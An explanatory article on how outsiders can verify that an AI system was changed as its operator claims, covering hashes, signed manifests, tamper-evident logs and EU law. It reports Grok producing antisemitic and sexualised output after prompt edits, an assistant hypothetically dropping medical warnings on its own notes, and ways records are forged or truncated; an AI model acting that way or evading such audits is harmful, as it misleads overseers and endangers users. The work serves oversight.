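# Witnessed state change: how outsiders can verify that an AI system was changed as recorded

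## What a claim that an AI system was changed says

Companies that run AI systems often retrain the underlying model, rewrite its instructions, add filters and withdraw old versions. Outsiders mostly learn of a change from the company's own announcement and usually have no other evidence of it. Cryptographers, hardware engineers and lawyers have worked on ways for independent observers to check the company's claims. Their proposals are easiest to follow with an example.

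In a hypothetical case, a company runs an assistant that occasionally gives dangerous advice about combining medicines. The company announces that on 1 March it replaced version 1 with version 2, which it had retrained to stop giving that advice. This may be entirely true, but a hospital whose patients use the assistant still has to decide whether to act as if the announcement is true.

The company here is the *operator*, the party that runs the system and makes the claim about its change. The hospital is a *relying party*, someone who must decide whether to believe the claim. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an internet standard for signed records about software, uses the same term for whoever checks the proofs that come with a product. A relying party can be a single user, a regulator or, in the hardest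 case, a state checking whether a hostile state is keeping an agreement on AI. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* starts from this hardest case.

A change to an AI system is a change to its *state*, which is everything that determines how it responds. That includes the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the instructions the operator places before each conversation, the tools the model can use, the settings, and the routing that sends a question to one model or another. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) adds safety filters and the documents the system retrieves information from, and points out that an operator can alter behaviour through any of these without changing the weights. The system's *policy* is its rule for choosing outputs or actions, meaning what it would answer to each possible question. Companies also use "policy" for their published rules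 about permitted use, which are a different thing.

A *change claim* states that a system went from one state to another at a given time by a given process. In the example, the states are versions 1 and 2, the time is 1 March, and the process is retraining. The promise that the dangerous advice has stopped is a further claim about the policy that the new state produces.

### Seven things to believe

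To accept the announcement in full, the hospital has to accept all of the following:

1. It is clear exactly which two systems the names "version 1" and "version 2" stand for.
2. Nobody has altered the record of them.
3. Someone outside the company saw that record.
4. The retraining that the company describes produced version 2.
5. Version 2 is what users get.
6. The assistant has stopped giving the dangerous advice.
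7. No other version is still running.

Each of these can be true while the others are false. Suppose that on 1 March, instead of retraining version 1, the company put a filter in front of it to catch questions about medicines. A week later, the company rewrote its internal record to describe a retraining. The advice has stopped, but everything else on the list is false. There is no version 2 to identify or serve, the record is a forgery that no outsider saw, and version 1 is still running behind the filter. The hospital might not care until someone words a question in a way the filter misses and version 1 gives the advice again.

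The same distinctions apply to real announcements. In January 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was criticised because its assistant Grok was generating undressed images of women and children. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on 9 January that Grok now required most users of the social network X to pay before it would make images, but that the change did not extend to the separate Grok app, which still made them for people without a subscription. X announced further measures on 14 January. A week later Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reported a think tank's finding that the overwhelming majority of the Grok users' content it had analysed showed nudity or sexual activity. That material dated from the middle of the month, so some of it may have been older than the new measures.

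In a later test by nine reporters, Grok went on producing such images even when told that the people shown had not consented, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. This result is harder to reconcile with the company's announcement, but the company may still have made exactly the change it announced. That change covered public posts on X and, outside those posts, applied only in certain unnamed jurisdictions where such images are illegal. An outsider cannot tell from the images alone whether the company skipped the change, made it badly, or made it somewhere other than where the reporters were testing.

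A claim that a model was retired can be true for some customers and false for others without anyone being dishonest. The AI company Anthropic retired its model Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.

Their survey of nine AI providers also gives a fair idea of what outsiders can check now. All nine attach dated or numbered versions to their models, and seven publish safety measurements. None offers a way to confirm that the model answering a customer is the one in the safety report. The provider's own system supplies the model name returned with each answer. One person scored the survey, and a second audited the evidence. The scoring used only public documents and ordinary access. The survey therefore provides little information about what providers may show regulators in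 private, but the hospital in the example has only the public material too.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Three tools from cryptography recur in nearly every proposal for closing this gap.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of data, computed by a fixed public procedure. In practice, no two different pieces of data have the same hash. SHA-256, a widely used procedure, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. It also works on a file of model weights hundreds of gigabytes long, and changing a single number in the file gives a completely different hash. Two people who each hold a copy of version 2 can check whether their copies match by comparing 64 characters.

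The matching hash does not show outsiders where the file came from. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) explain why in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*. An outsider can often rebuild ordinary software from its source code and compare hashes, but repeating a training run does not produce an identical file, so a hash cannot show whether the declared procedure made the file. The company in the example could slightly change a few numbers in version 1, hash the result and call it version 2.

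A *digital signature* ties a piece of data to whoever holds a secret number called the private key. The holder combines the key with the data to make the signature. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody without the private key should be able to produce it. Web browsers use such a scheme to check that they have reached an authentic website. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* gives this example, then describes an improved attack, found with one of the company's models, on a signature scheme called HAWK. Because attacks can weaken a scheme, a record that people must be able to trust for decades may need new signatures during that time.

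Suppose the company signs the line "version 2, in service from 1 March". The signature check fails if somebody later changes March to April, but it passes if the line was already false when the company signed it.

A *commitment* is a published value that fixes data without revealing it, so nobody can swap the data later. For example, someone who wants to prove after an election that she predicted the result could publish a hash of her prediction beforehand. But if the prediction is just "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches, so she hashes it together with a long random string and reveals both after the vote. An operator can do the same with its weights, which it will not want competitors to see. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes requiring this for every model checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training.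 Developers would lodge the commitments with at least one independent governing body and keep the checkpoints themselves secret.

Commitments are already used for something similar. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of security flaws that its models have found in open-source software, with 7,349 entries as of 2 November. Each entry is a hash of one finding's details, which stay hidden until the time allowed for fixing the flaw has run out. Anyone can then check the details against the hash. The dates deserve less confidence because, by the company's own account, they come from its internal records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. Someone who saved a copy of the page on a given day can be certain that the hashes on it existed by then, but other readers have to take the company's word for the dates.

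### The argument for witnesses

The person with the saved copy informally does the job of a *witness*. A witness is a party independent of the operator that observes a record or event and signs what it observed. The argument for having witnesses has four premises.

1. The operator can misreport a change.
2. It sometimes gains by misreporting.
3. A record that the operator alone holds cannot expose the misreport.
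4. An independent observer's signed record can.

If all four hold, relying parties have good reason to want a witness. Few would dispute that operators can misreport, since providers fill in their own model names. They can also do so without lying, for example when an engineer updates nine of ten data centres and the press office announces that the update is complete.

Companies sometimes gain by making false claims about changes to their products, which is easiest to see outside AI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes one such claim. Volkswagen's engineers could not build a diesel engine that both met American emissions limits and appealed to enough buyers. They wrote software that recognised the official test and ran the emissions controls properly only during it; on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted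 nitrogen oxides. In 2014 they improved the software's ability to recognise a test bench, partly by having it use the angle of the steering wheel, and installed the new function in existing cars through a software update. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions.

Most of what Volkswagen's customers would have checked was in order, since the update existed, was installed in the cars, and ran. Only the account of what it did was false. The charges against individual employees were accusations when the U.S. Department of Justice announced them, but the company itself stipulated in its plea agreement with the department that the statement of facts was true. This case doesn't show how often AI operators misreport changes. The premise is only that they sometimes do, and a company that has promised a regulator an expensive fix has a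 clear motive to misreport it.

The premise about the operator's own records is a little too strong, since courts and whistleblowers do get the truth out of company files. But a relying party cannot count on that, because whoever holds the only copy of a record can rewrite it, compute new hashes and sign it again, or destroy it. Volkswagen's guilty plea included obstruction of justice for destroying documents. A relying party cannot count on the operator's own test results either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates self-reported evaluations as highly feasible and available in under a year, but as giving very little confidence on their own. An append-only log, to which the operator can add entries but from which it cannot remove or alter any unnoticed, helps, but someone outside has to keep a record of the log's earlier state.

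A witness keeps that record. Suppose an outside auditor signs a line containing the hash of version 2 on 1 March. In June the dangerous advice reappears, and the company gives investigators a cleaner file, claiming it has run that file since March. The file's hash doesn't match the one the auditor signed, and the company cannot alter the auditor's copy.

Outsiders can also catch a misreport without witnesses. In the Volkswagen case, the breakthrough came from researchers at West Virginia University, who had signed no record of any update. They compared the cars' emissions on the road with those on the test bench and published the discrepancy in March 2014. Their measurements showed that something was wrong but not what, so the company spent more than 18 months afterwards offering regulators innocent explanations. A signed record would have helped the regulators with the narrower problem of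 holding the company to one account of what it had installed and when. Outsiders can test AI systems in a similar way, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way.

### Two objections

One general objection is that a witness may vouch for a false entry. A company could write "retrained to remove dangerous advice" beside the hash of a barely altered file, and once the auditor signs, the false entry carries an outsider's signature. The objection is correct, and a reply has to start by limiting what the signature means. It covers only what the witness observed, which may be no more than that the entry existed on that date.

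The operator can no longer take the entry back. Birkholz and colleagues concede that their system does not prevent dishonest parties from making statements, and claim only that it holds them accountable. But holding an operator accountable for a false entry requires evidence that contradicts it. For the retraining, an inspector might re-run randomly chosen stretches of the declared training and compare the results, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes for agreements between states. Each of the seven parts needs evidence suited to it, so a full reply to this objection is technical and has to address each part separately. Where no such evidence exists, the witness does little more than preserve a false entry.

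The other objection is that relying parties must trust the witnesses, so the problem has only moved. Better cryptography will not solve this, because a bribed auditor's signature is as valid as an honest auditor's. Whether the witnesses can be trusted depends on how people choose them, who pays them and how many must agree. Suppose, for illustration, that each witness has a one in ten chance of signing a statement it knows to be false. If three must sign and they act independently, the chance that all three sign is one in a thousand. If all three depend on the operator for their income and would give way under the same pressure, the chance may be close to one in ten. The hospital might accept three auditors who would risk losing other clients if they signed falsely, while a state checking on a rival will probably want its own witness.

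## When two versions of an AI system count as the same

Before an auditor can sign a statement that version 2 went into service on 1 March, someone has to write down what version 2 consists of. The file of weights is only one part of the system's state.

### Listing the parts

For the hypothetical assistant, a full description would cover these parts:

| Part | What it does | What the operator would hash |
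|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | The weight files |
| Number format | Sets how finely the system stores each weight | The weight files in the form that users get |
| System prompt | Instructs the model before each conversation | The text and any switches that alter it |
| Tools | Let the model search, calculate or run programs | The tools' code and the descriptions the model reads |
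| Filters | Block or rewrite questions and answers | The filters' code, word lists and weights |
| Routing | Sends each question to one model or another | The routing rule and every model it can choose |
| Sampling settings | Set how much chance enters the choice of each word | The settings file |

A *manifest* is a list that pairs the name of each part with its hash. Hashing the list gives a single 64-character value for the whole system. If an engineer changes one word of the system prompt, the prompt's entry changes and so does the overall value. The other entries stay the same, so an auditor can tell which part the engineer changed without reading it.

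The software security foundation OpenSSF has a format for signing models that lists the hash of every file in a bundle, such as weights, configuration files and training datasets, and puts one signature over the list. A company that runs an assistant would have to add its prompt, filters and routing rule, which are also files it can hash.

Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) reproduces the prompt that xAI published for its Grok 3 model, and the file is a template. One switch removes a line about searching the web, and another adds a passage about remembering earlier conversations. Those two switches alone can produce four different prompts from one file with one hash, so the manifest has to record how the operator set them.

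Settings on the operator's servers are also easy to leave out when comparing versions. In July 2026 a security researcher known as Cereblab found that xAI's programming tool Grok Build was copying users' entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage. When Cereblab repeated the tests a few hours after publishing the finding, xAI's servers were sending the tool a new setting that turned the uploads off, according to the Russian-language report *Илон Маск пообещал удалить все данные пользователей после скандала с утечкой кода* (2026). The company had released no new version, so anyone who compared hashes of the program on their own computer would have found no change.

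No manifest can cover everything that reaches the model. If the assistant searches the web, the company can hash the search tool but not next week's web pages. Those pages have to count as input to the system, like the patients' questions.

### Exact and functional identity

Two versions have *exact identity* if their manifests have the same hash. An auditor can check this in moments, without making any judgement calls. But the check doesn't show how much a difference matters, since correcting a spelling mistake and completely retraining the system both produce a new hash.

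Two versions have *functional identity* if they give the same outputs, within a tolerance. Making this precise takes three choices: a set of questions, a measure of difference, and a limit. One common measure works on probabilities, because a model usually picks its words partly by chance. Let p(y) be the probability that one version gives answer y to a question, and q(y) the probability that the other version does. The distance between them on that question is

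d = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

with the sum running over all possible answers. It is 0 if the two versions answer with identical probabilities and 1 if they have no answer in common. Suppose version 1 warns about a certain pair of medicines in 90% of conversations and a new version does so in 86%. Counting only "warns" and "does not warn" as answers, the distance is 0.04. If the limit is 0.05, the two versions count as the same.

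Small permitted differences can add up, however. A third version that gives the warning in 82% of conversations is within the limit when the auditor compares it with the 86% version, but its distance from version 1 is 0.08. A company could honestly report "no significant change" at every update and end up with a very different assistant. Exact identity doesn't have this problem, because if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. With functional identity, the auditor has to compare each new version with one fixed reference version.

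An average can also hide large changes. A limit of 0.01 on the average distance over 10,000 questions would let the company completely reverse the answers to 100 of them if it left the rest unchanged, and all 100 might be about medicines. The hospital would do better to set a strict limit for each question about medicines and a loose one for requests to write poems. It also shouldn't let the company choose the questions.

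Two identical versions of a system can still give different outputs. Some of the variation is deliberate randomness, but chips can also add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and rounding then produces slightly different totals. An outsider who gets two different answers to one question therefore can't conclude that the system changed, and needs statistical tests on many answers.

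### Four hard cases

Operators often compress a model's weights to save memory. Storing 405 billion weights takes about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 203 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so the compression replaces each weight with one of those values. The hashes of the weight files all change, although nobody has retrained the model and it may answer most questions much as before.

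Under exact identity, the compressed model is a new system, and it seems right to record it as one. Rounding can change a close decision, and a dishonest operator might choose weights so that bad behaviour appears only after compression. Safety tests should therefore use the compressed version if that is what patients get. The file's origin is easy to check because simple rounding, unlike training, gives the same result every time. An auditor with access to the original weights can repeat the compression and compare hashes.

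Suppose the company starts routing short questions to a smaller, cheaper model but still labels the service and its answers "version 2". The weights of version 2 haven't changed, but a manifest that includes the routing rule will show that the routing has. Even under a fixed rule, two patients with similar questions may get answers from different models, though the system as a whole stays the same. If the hospital wants to know which model answered a particular patient, it needs a record for each answer as well as a manifest for the service.

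A full rollback passes both tests. If the company goes back to version 1 in April, the April manifest correctly has the same hash as the February one, because the system is the same. The hospital still needs to know, because the dangerous advice has returned. The record therefore has to list manifests by date and include the rollback as a new entry, even though its hash is already in the record. Restoring only part of the old system may produce a combination that has never run before, such as an old system prompt with newer weights, and test results for the old system don't carry over to it.

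The most awkward case is an assistant that updates its own memory, for example by keeping notes on past conversations. Its state changes all day, so a manifest that covers the notes is out of date within minutes. The company could publish a commitment to the notes every midnight, but that would leave the changes in between unrecorded. Or it could leave the notes out of the manifest and hash only the rule for writing them. The assistant would then count as the same system after its notes changed, much as a bank's software is the same after a day of deposits.

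That comparison works as long as the notes are only data. If the assistant writes down "patients dislike warnings about alcohol" and from then on leaves the warnings out, the note has the same effect as a line in the system prompt. A manifest without it no longer describes the system patients are using.

### The edit to Grok's system prompt

In May 2025, a change to Grok's prompt alone had a very visible effect. Users of X asked Grok about baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service, and got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. Newsday (2025) reports that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer on the same subject. Chatbot answers normally vary, but Grok's kept making nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that someone had written the response into the system.

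Golbeck was nearly right. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok reply bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change bypassed the company's review process and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In its statement, xAI neither named the person nor quoted the edit. Grok had already given one researcher what it presented as the altered text, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* rightly warns against relying on that, because chatbots make things up.

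Outsiders had caught an earlier edit more directly. In February 2025, X users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They could see it because xAI let users read the prompt, Fortune (2025) reports. An xAI co-founder confirmed that an employee had added the line without asking anyone.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. This was an improvement because readers could criticise the instructions, and anyone who saved a copy could hold the company to what it had published. But a published prompt is still a claim about what the system runs, and two months later that claim proved incomplete.

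On 7 July 2025 an update to Grok's code pulled in old instructions. Grok then praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks, and the update stayed live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the lines that xAI blamed, including one telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went into use. An automatic copy of the prompt file might still have missed these lines if they entered through other code. Hashing the full text that the model receives would be more reliable.

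Outsiders can run experiments with published prompts. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions through xAI's API, putting prompts from different dates before the questions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that by the 11 July prompt, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions. A business version of Grok that didn't use these prompts gave much more neutral answers.

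This is good evidence that editing the prompt is enough to break functional identity, but weaker evidence about what users of X saw on a given day. The reporters could replay only the prompts they had, and they could not check that the model they reached had the same weights as the one on X in May or July. According to The Decoder, xAI restored an earlier prompt on 15 July. A match between the two texts would confirm that the prompt was rolled back, but not that the rest of the system was.

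Few AI companies publish even their system prompts. Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that only Anthropic and xAI did so, out of eight developers, and that Anthropic's published prompts left out the descriptions of the model's tools. In April 2026, Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat products. SourcePulse's undated listing *grok-prompts* puts the last change to xAI's public collection six months earlier. xAI may have stopped editing its prompts or stopped publishing the edits, and the collection alone doesn't show which.

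In September 2026, Willison (2026) noted in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic publishes current and past prompts for its consumer apps but not for Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Musk has promised to publish all of X's code and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that it matches the code X is running, according to It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source*. If they get enough access, these reviewers could provide the check that was missing in July 2025.

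### Signing a model

A manifest is more useful if outsiders can tell who issued it. Sigstore is a project that lets programmers sign open-source software, and it now works for AI models too. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, describe the procedure:

1. The publisher hashes the model's files. The software can split large files into pieces, hash each piece, and then hash the list of results.
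2. The publisher logs in to an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives a token confirming the login.
3. The publisher's computer creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate linking the public key to the publisher's identity. The certificate typically lasts about ten minutes.
4. The publisher signs the hash with the private key, which it then no longer needs.
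5. The hash, signature and certificate go into Sigstore's public append-only log. The log returns an inclusion proof, which is evidence that the entry is in it.
6. A user who downloads the model hashes the files again and checks the result against the signature, the certificate and the proof.

With the short-lived keys, publishers don't have to look after keys of their own. An older signing method on the model-sharing site Hugging Face required them to, and fewer than 2% of the models there used it.

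Hashing takes up most of the time needed to hash, sign and log a model. On a server with 240 gigabytes of memory, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed a 14-gigabyte model in 0.88 seconds. The largest model they tried, Llama 3.1 405B, had 2,276 gigabytes of files and took 32 minutes. Signing and logging added less than a second in each case. Even the longest of these times is a small delay for a company that releases a new version every few weeks.

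The signature ties a set of files to an identity, and users have to know which identity to expect. IBM's instructions for verifying its Granite models give the exact address to check for. Without that address, a user might accept a valid signature from an impostor with a similar name, and attackers have already uploaded models to Hugging Face under names that imitate well-known organisations. Someone who takes over the real publisher's login can sign as the publisher. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that publishers watch the log for signatures they did not make, which exposes the fraud but only after it has happened.

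Google (2025) states that logging makes it impossible to show different versions to different users, which is called a split view. That depends on everyone seeing the same log, which takes further mechanisms to ensure.

Meiklejohn and colleagues state that users cannot learn from a signature, even a genuine one, how a model behaves or how the publisher produced it. The company in the example could also go back to version 1, whose old signature would still be valid. Patients never download the assistant, so they have no files to hash. For them, the signature establishes which files the company has declared, and someone else has to check that those files are the ones in use.

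### "Substantial modification" in EU law

The EU's AI Act uses a different test of sameness. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3* reproduces the Act's definition, which covers changes after the system reaches the market that are "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment carried out by the provider". The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which it was assessed.

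This test can give a different result from both kinds of identity. If the provider planned from the start to compress the weights, and the assessment covered that, compression is not a substantial modification even though the weight files all have new hashes. If a provider starts selling an unchanged customer-service model for screening job applicants, the files and the answers may be identical, but the purpose is new. Under Article 43 of the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation.

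The unauthorised edit to Grok was certainly unplanned, but that alone would not make it a substantial modification. The test also depends on compliance with requirements written for high-risk systems, and a general chatbot on a social network would not normally count as high-risk. This part of the law would therefore probably not cover the edit, even though the public had good reason to want to know about it.

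A manifest can help a regulator apply the legal test by showing which part of the system changed. To tell whether the provider had planned the change, the regulator also needs the original assessment, which the public normally cannot see. Because the provider writes that assessment, it has a reason to describe its planned changes broadly and so avoid new assessments later. It is still unclear how broad a description regulators will accept. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* reported in June 2026 that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, and that providers would not have to comply with the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028.

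## Records that cannot be altered unnoticed

A manifest dated 1 March helps the hospital only if it has not changed since. Cryptographers have known since about 1990 how to make a record *tamper-evident*, which means that outsiders can detect any later change. Their methods need only hashes and someone outside the company who keeps a few of them.

Suppose the company's log grows from four entries in early March to seven in April. Each entry contains the hash of that day's manifest.

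| Entry | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 January | Version 1 goes into service |
| 2 | 2 February | New system prompt |
| 3 | 14 February | New filter |
| 4 | 1 March | Version 2 goes into service |
| 5 | 18 March | New routing rule |
| 6 | 6 April | Rollback to version 1 |
| 7 | 9 April | Return to version 2 |

### Hash chains

In a *hash chain*, the company hashes entry 1, joins the result to entry 2 and hashes the two together, and so on. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, give the rule, which for entries E₁, E₂ and so on is

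Y₁ = H(E₁), and then Yₙ = H(Eₙ ‖ Yₙ₋₁)

where H is the hash procedure and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Every hash depends on all the entries before it. If somebody changes the date in entry 2, then Y₂, Y₃ and Y₄ all come out different. An auditor who wrote down Y₄ in March can recompute the chain from the entries and see that it no longer matches.

She has to keep only 64 characters, however long the log is. Without that copy, though, the company could simply recompute the chain.

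Chains are also slow to check, because an auditor needs every later entry to confirm that an old one belongs to the chain. Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimate in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that proving that a log of 80 million events contains one randomly chosen event might take 800 megabytes of data.

### Linked timestamping

Hash chains came into use for proving dates. Someone who wants to show when she wrote a document can send its hash to a timestamping service, which returns a signed certificate with the hash and the date. But the service could sign a false date for a friend. Haber and Stornetta (1991) solved this in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* by linking the certificates. The service numbers each certificate and adds data from the previous one, including a hash. It also tells each client who made the next request.

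Suppose that on 20 March the company bribes the service to certify that it registered version 2 on 1 March. Strangers already hold the real certificates that the service issued for 1 March. The service can't fit a new one between them without finding two different pieces of data with the same hash. A regulator who doubts a certificate can ask the next client in line for hers, then the client after her. The service can't date a certificate in the future either, because it would need data from requests that nobody has made yet. Haber and Stornetta conclude that the only fraud left is to invent a chain of certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

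They also proposed a scheme that needs no central service. The document's hash feeds a random-number generator, which picks a group of users, and each of them signs the hash and the date. A forger needs a document whose hash picks only people willing to lie. If half of all users would lie and the group has 80 members, the forger would have to try about 2⁸⁰ documents (roughly a 1 followed by 24 zeros).

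Publishing the latest hash in a newspaper makes an invented chain much harder to pass off, because a forger would also have to alter the copies in libraries. The company Surety has run a hash chain since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), which shows photographs of Haber in 2018 with the current hash circled in the New York Times.

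A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain date, but the file may be much older. For example, the company might have trained version 2 the previous autumn. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) point out in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* that proving a document is no older than a certain date requires including something in it that nobody could have predicted, such as that day's closing share prices.

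Their paper also corrects earlier advice on renewing timestamps. If mathematicians find a weakness in a hash procedure, all the timestamps that rely on it become doubtful, so their owners need to renew them with a better procedure before that happens. The 1991 paper had suggested timestamping the old certificate again, but once someone can make two files with the same old hash, the certificate fits both. The owner therefore has to timestamp the file and the certificate together. An AI company would have to keep the weights of retired versions, because it can't renew a timestamp for a file it has deleted.

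### Merkle trees

Bayer and colleagues also replaced the chain with a tree, a structure that the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had used earlier for another purpose. In a *Merkle tree*, the company hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash, the *root*, remains. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, a specification also known as RFC 6962, set out exact rules:

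- The hash of an entry is SHA-256(0 ‖ entry).
- The hash of a pair is SHA-256(1 ‖ left ‖ right).
- The left branch takes the largest power of two that is smaller than the number of entries, and the right branch takes the rest.

The leading 0 or 1 is a single byte that prevents a cheat from presenting two joined hashes from the middle of the tree as if they were an entry.

In March there are four entries, and the company computes their hashes, a, b, c and d. It hashes a with b to get g, c with d to get h, and g with h to get the root, k. By April there are seven entries. The left branch covers the first four, so its hash is still k. The right branch covers the three new entries, and its hash is l. The company hashes k with l to get the new root.

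```
                root
           ______|_______
          |              |
          k              l
       ___|___        ___|___
      |       |      |       |
      g       h      i       j
     / \     / \    / \      |
    a   b   c   d  e   f     |
    |   |   |   |  |   |     |
    1   2   3   4  5   6     7
```

The company signs the root together with the time and the number of entries. This signed summary is the *tree head*.

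An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the log. The hospital has the text of entry 4, which announces version 2, and the April tree head. The company sends it three hashes: c, g and l. The hospital then does the following:

1. It hashes entry 4 to get d.
2. It hashes c with d to get h.
3. It hashes g with h to get k.
4. It hashes k with l and compares the result with the root in the tree head.

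If the two match, entry 4 is in the log. To make a different entry pass, the company would have to find other data with the same hash. The hospital learns nothing about the content of the other six entries, which the company may prefer to keep private.

A *consistency proof* shows that an older log is the beginning of a newer one. The auditor kept the March tree head, whose root is k, and now receives the April one. The company sends her a single hash, l, and she checks that hashing k with l gives the April root. If the company had changed entry 2 since March, b would be different, and so would g, k and the April root. To pass the check, the company would have to find a replacement for l that gives this changed April root when hashed with the old k, which in practice it can't do.

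This proof is short because four is a power of two, so the whole March tree is one branch of the later tree. If the auditor's tree head had covered only three entries, she would need c, d, g and l.

An inclusion proof needs at most one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds one level. The maximum for n entries is log₂ n hashes, rounded up, so a million entries need about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A consistency proof for the same log needs at most 21. For the log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned a 3-kilobyte proof, compared with 800 megabytes for the chain.

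A chain is enough for a company that changes its assistant twice a week. Trees become worthwhile when the company logs every answer or when thousands of companies share one log.

### Certificate Transparency

The web has used such logs on a large scale for more than a decade. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate in which a *certificate authority* vouches that a public key belongs to that site. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes the attack as a wake-up call that led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for certificates. Laurie and colleagues, then at Google, wrote its specification.

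An authority sends each new certificate to logs run by several independent organisations. A log's server immediately returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. Many browsers refuse a certificate that doesn't come with such promises from at least two logs. Website owners, or firms working for them, run *monitors*, which check new entries for certificates the owners never requested. In June 2016, Google's Chrome browser began requiring logging for all new certificates from Symantec, which had issued 187 certificates without the website owners' knowledge. In April 2018, it extended the rule to new certificates from every authority.

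In September 2025 the logs exposed twelve certificates that the Croatian authority Fina had issued for the internet address 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare uses this address for a service that looks up websites' numerical addresses, and had authorised none of them. On 3 September, when three were still valid, Zhang (2025) reported the certificates to a public mailing list in *Incident Report*. Fina said it had made them for internal tests and typed in the wrong address. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them.

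The logs worked, but the first of these certificates dated from February 2024, and nobody raised the alarm for about eighteen months. Cloudflare runs a monitor for its customers, but it admits that the system didn't send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses, and that it hadn't turned on alerts for all its own domains because it had too little filtering to cope with their number. Laurie and colleagues had warned that the logs don't detect bad certificates themselves and rely on interested parties to look for them.

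Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that use Cloudflare's lookup service don't, so Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs without those programs rejecting them. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (O'Brien, Westerbaan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new kind of certificate with public logging built in.

AI has no equivalent of the browser that rejects an unlogged certificate. The hospital's software could in principle reject answers from any version missing from the log, but it cannot confirm which version produced them. Until relying parties can reject unlogged versions, an AI company loses little by leaving a version out of the log.

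### False, missing and deleted entries

A company can pass every check described so far and still mislead the hospital, because hashing preserves a false entry just as it does a true one. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that records what AI agents do, signs each record and puts it in a Merkle log. The paper states that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it.

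An engineer can also change the system prompt without making an entry. The hashes in the log all remain correct, and nobody can ask for an inclusion proof of an entry they don't know about. Some omissions are innocent. NovaFabric drops events when its local storage fills up, because its designer didn't want record-keeping to delay the agent. In tests on ten scenarios, it recorded every expected call to a model, but its overall completeness score was about 65%, largely because it doesn't yet capture some kinds of event.

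Another way to cheat is *truncation*, which means deleting the newest entries. Ma and Tsudik point out that an intruder naturally wants to remove the entries from just before the break-in. A hash chain remains valid when its end is missing, because each hash covers only what came before it.

This weakness persists in new AI software. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype designed to remove passwords and personal data from a shared screen before an AI assistant sees it. The prototype records its decisions in a hash chain. The paper reports that the function that checks the chain catches edited and reordered entries but accepts a shortened log, even an empty one.

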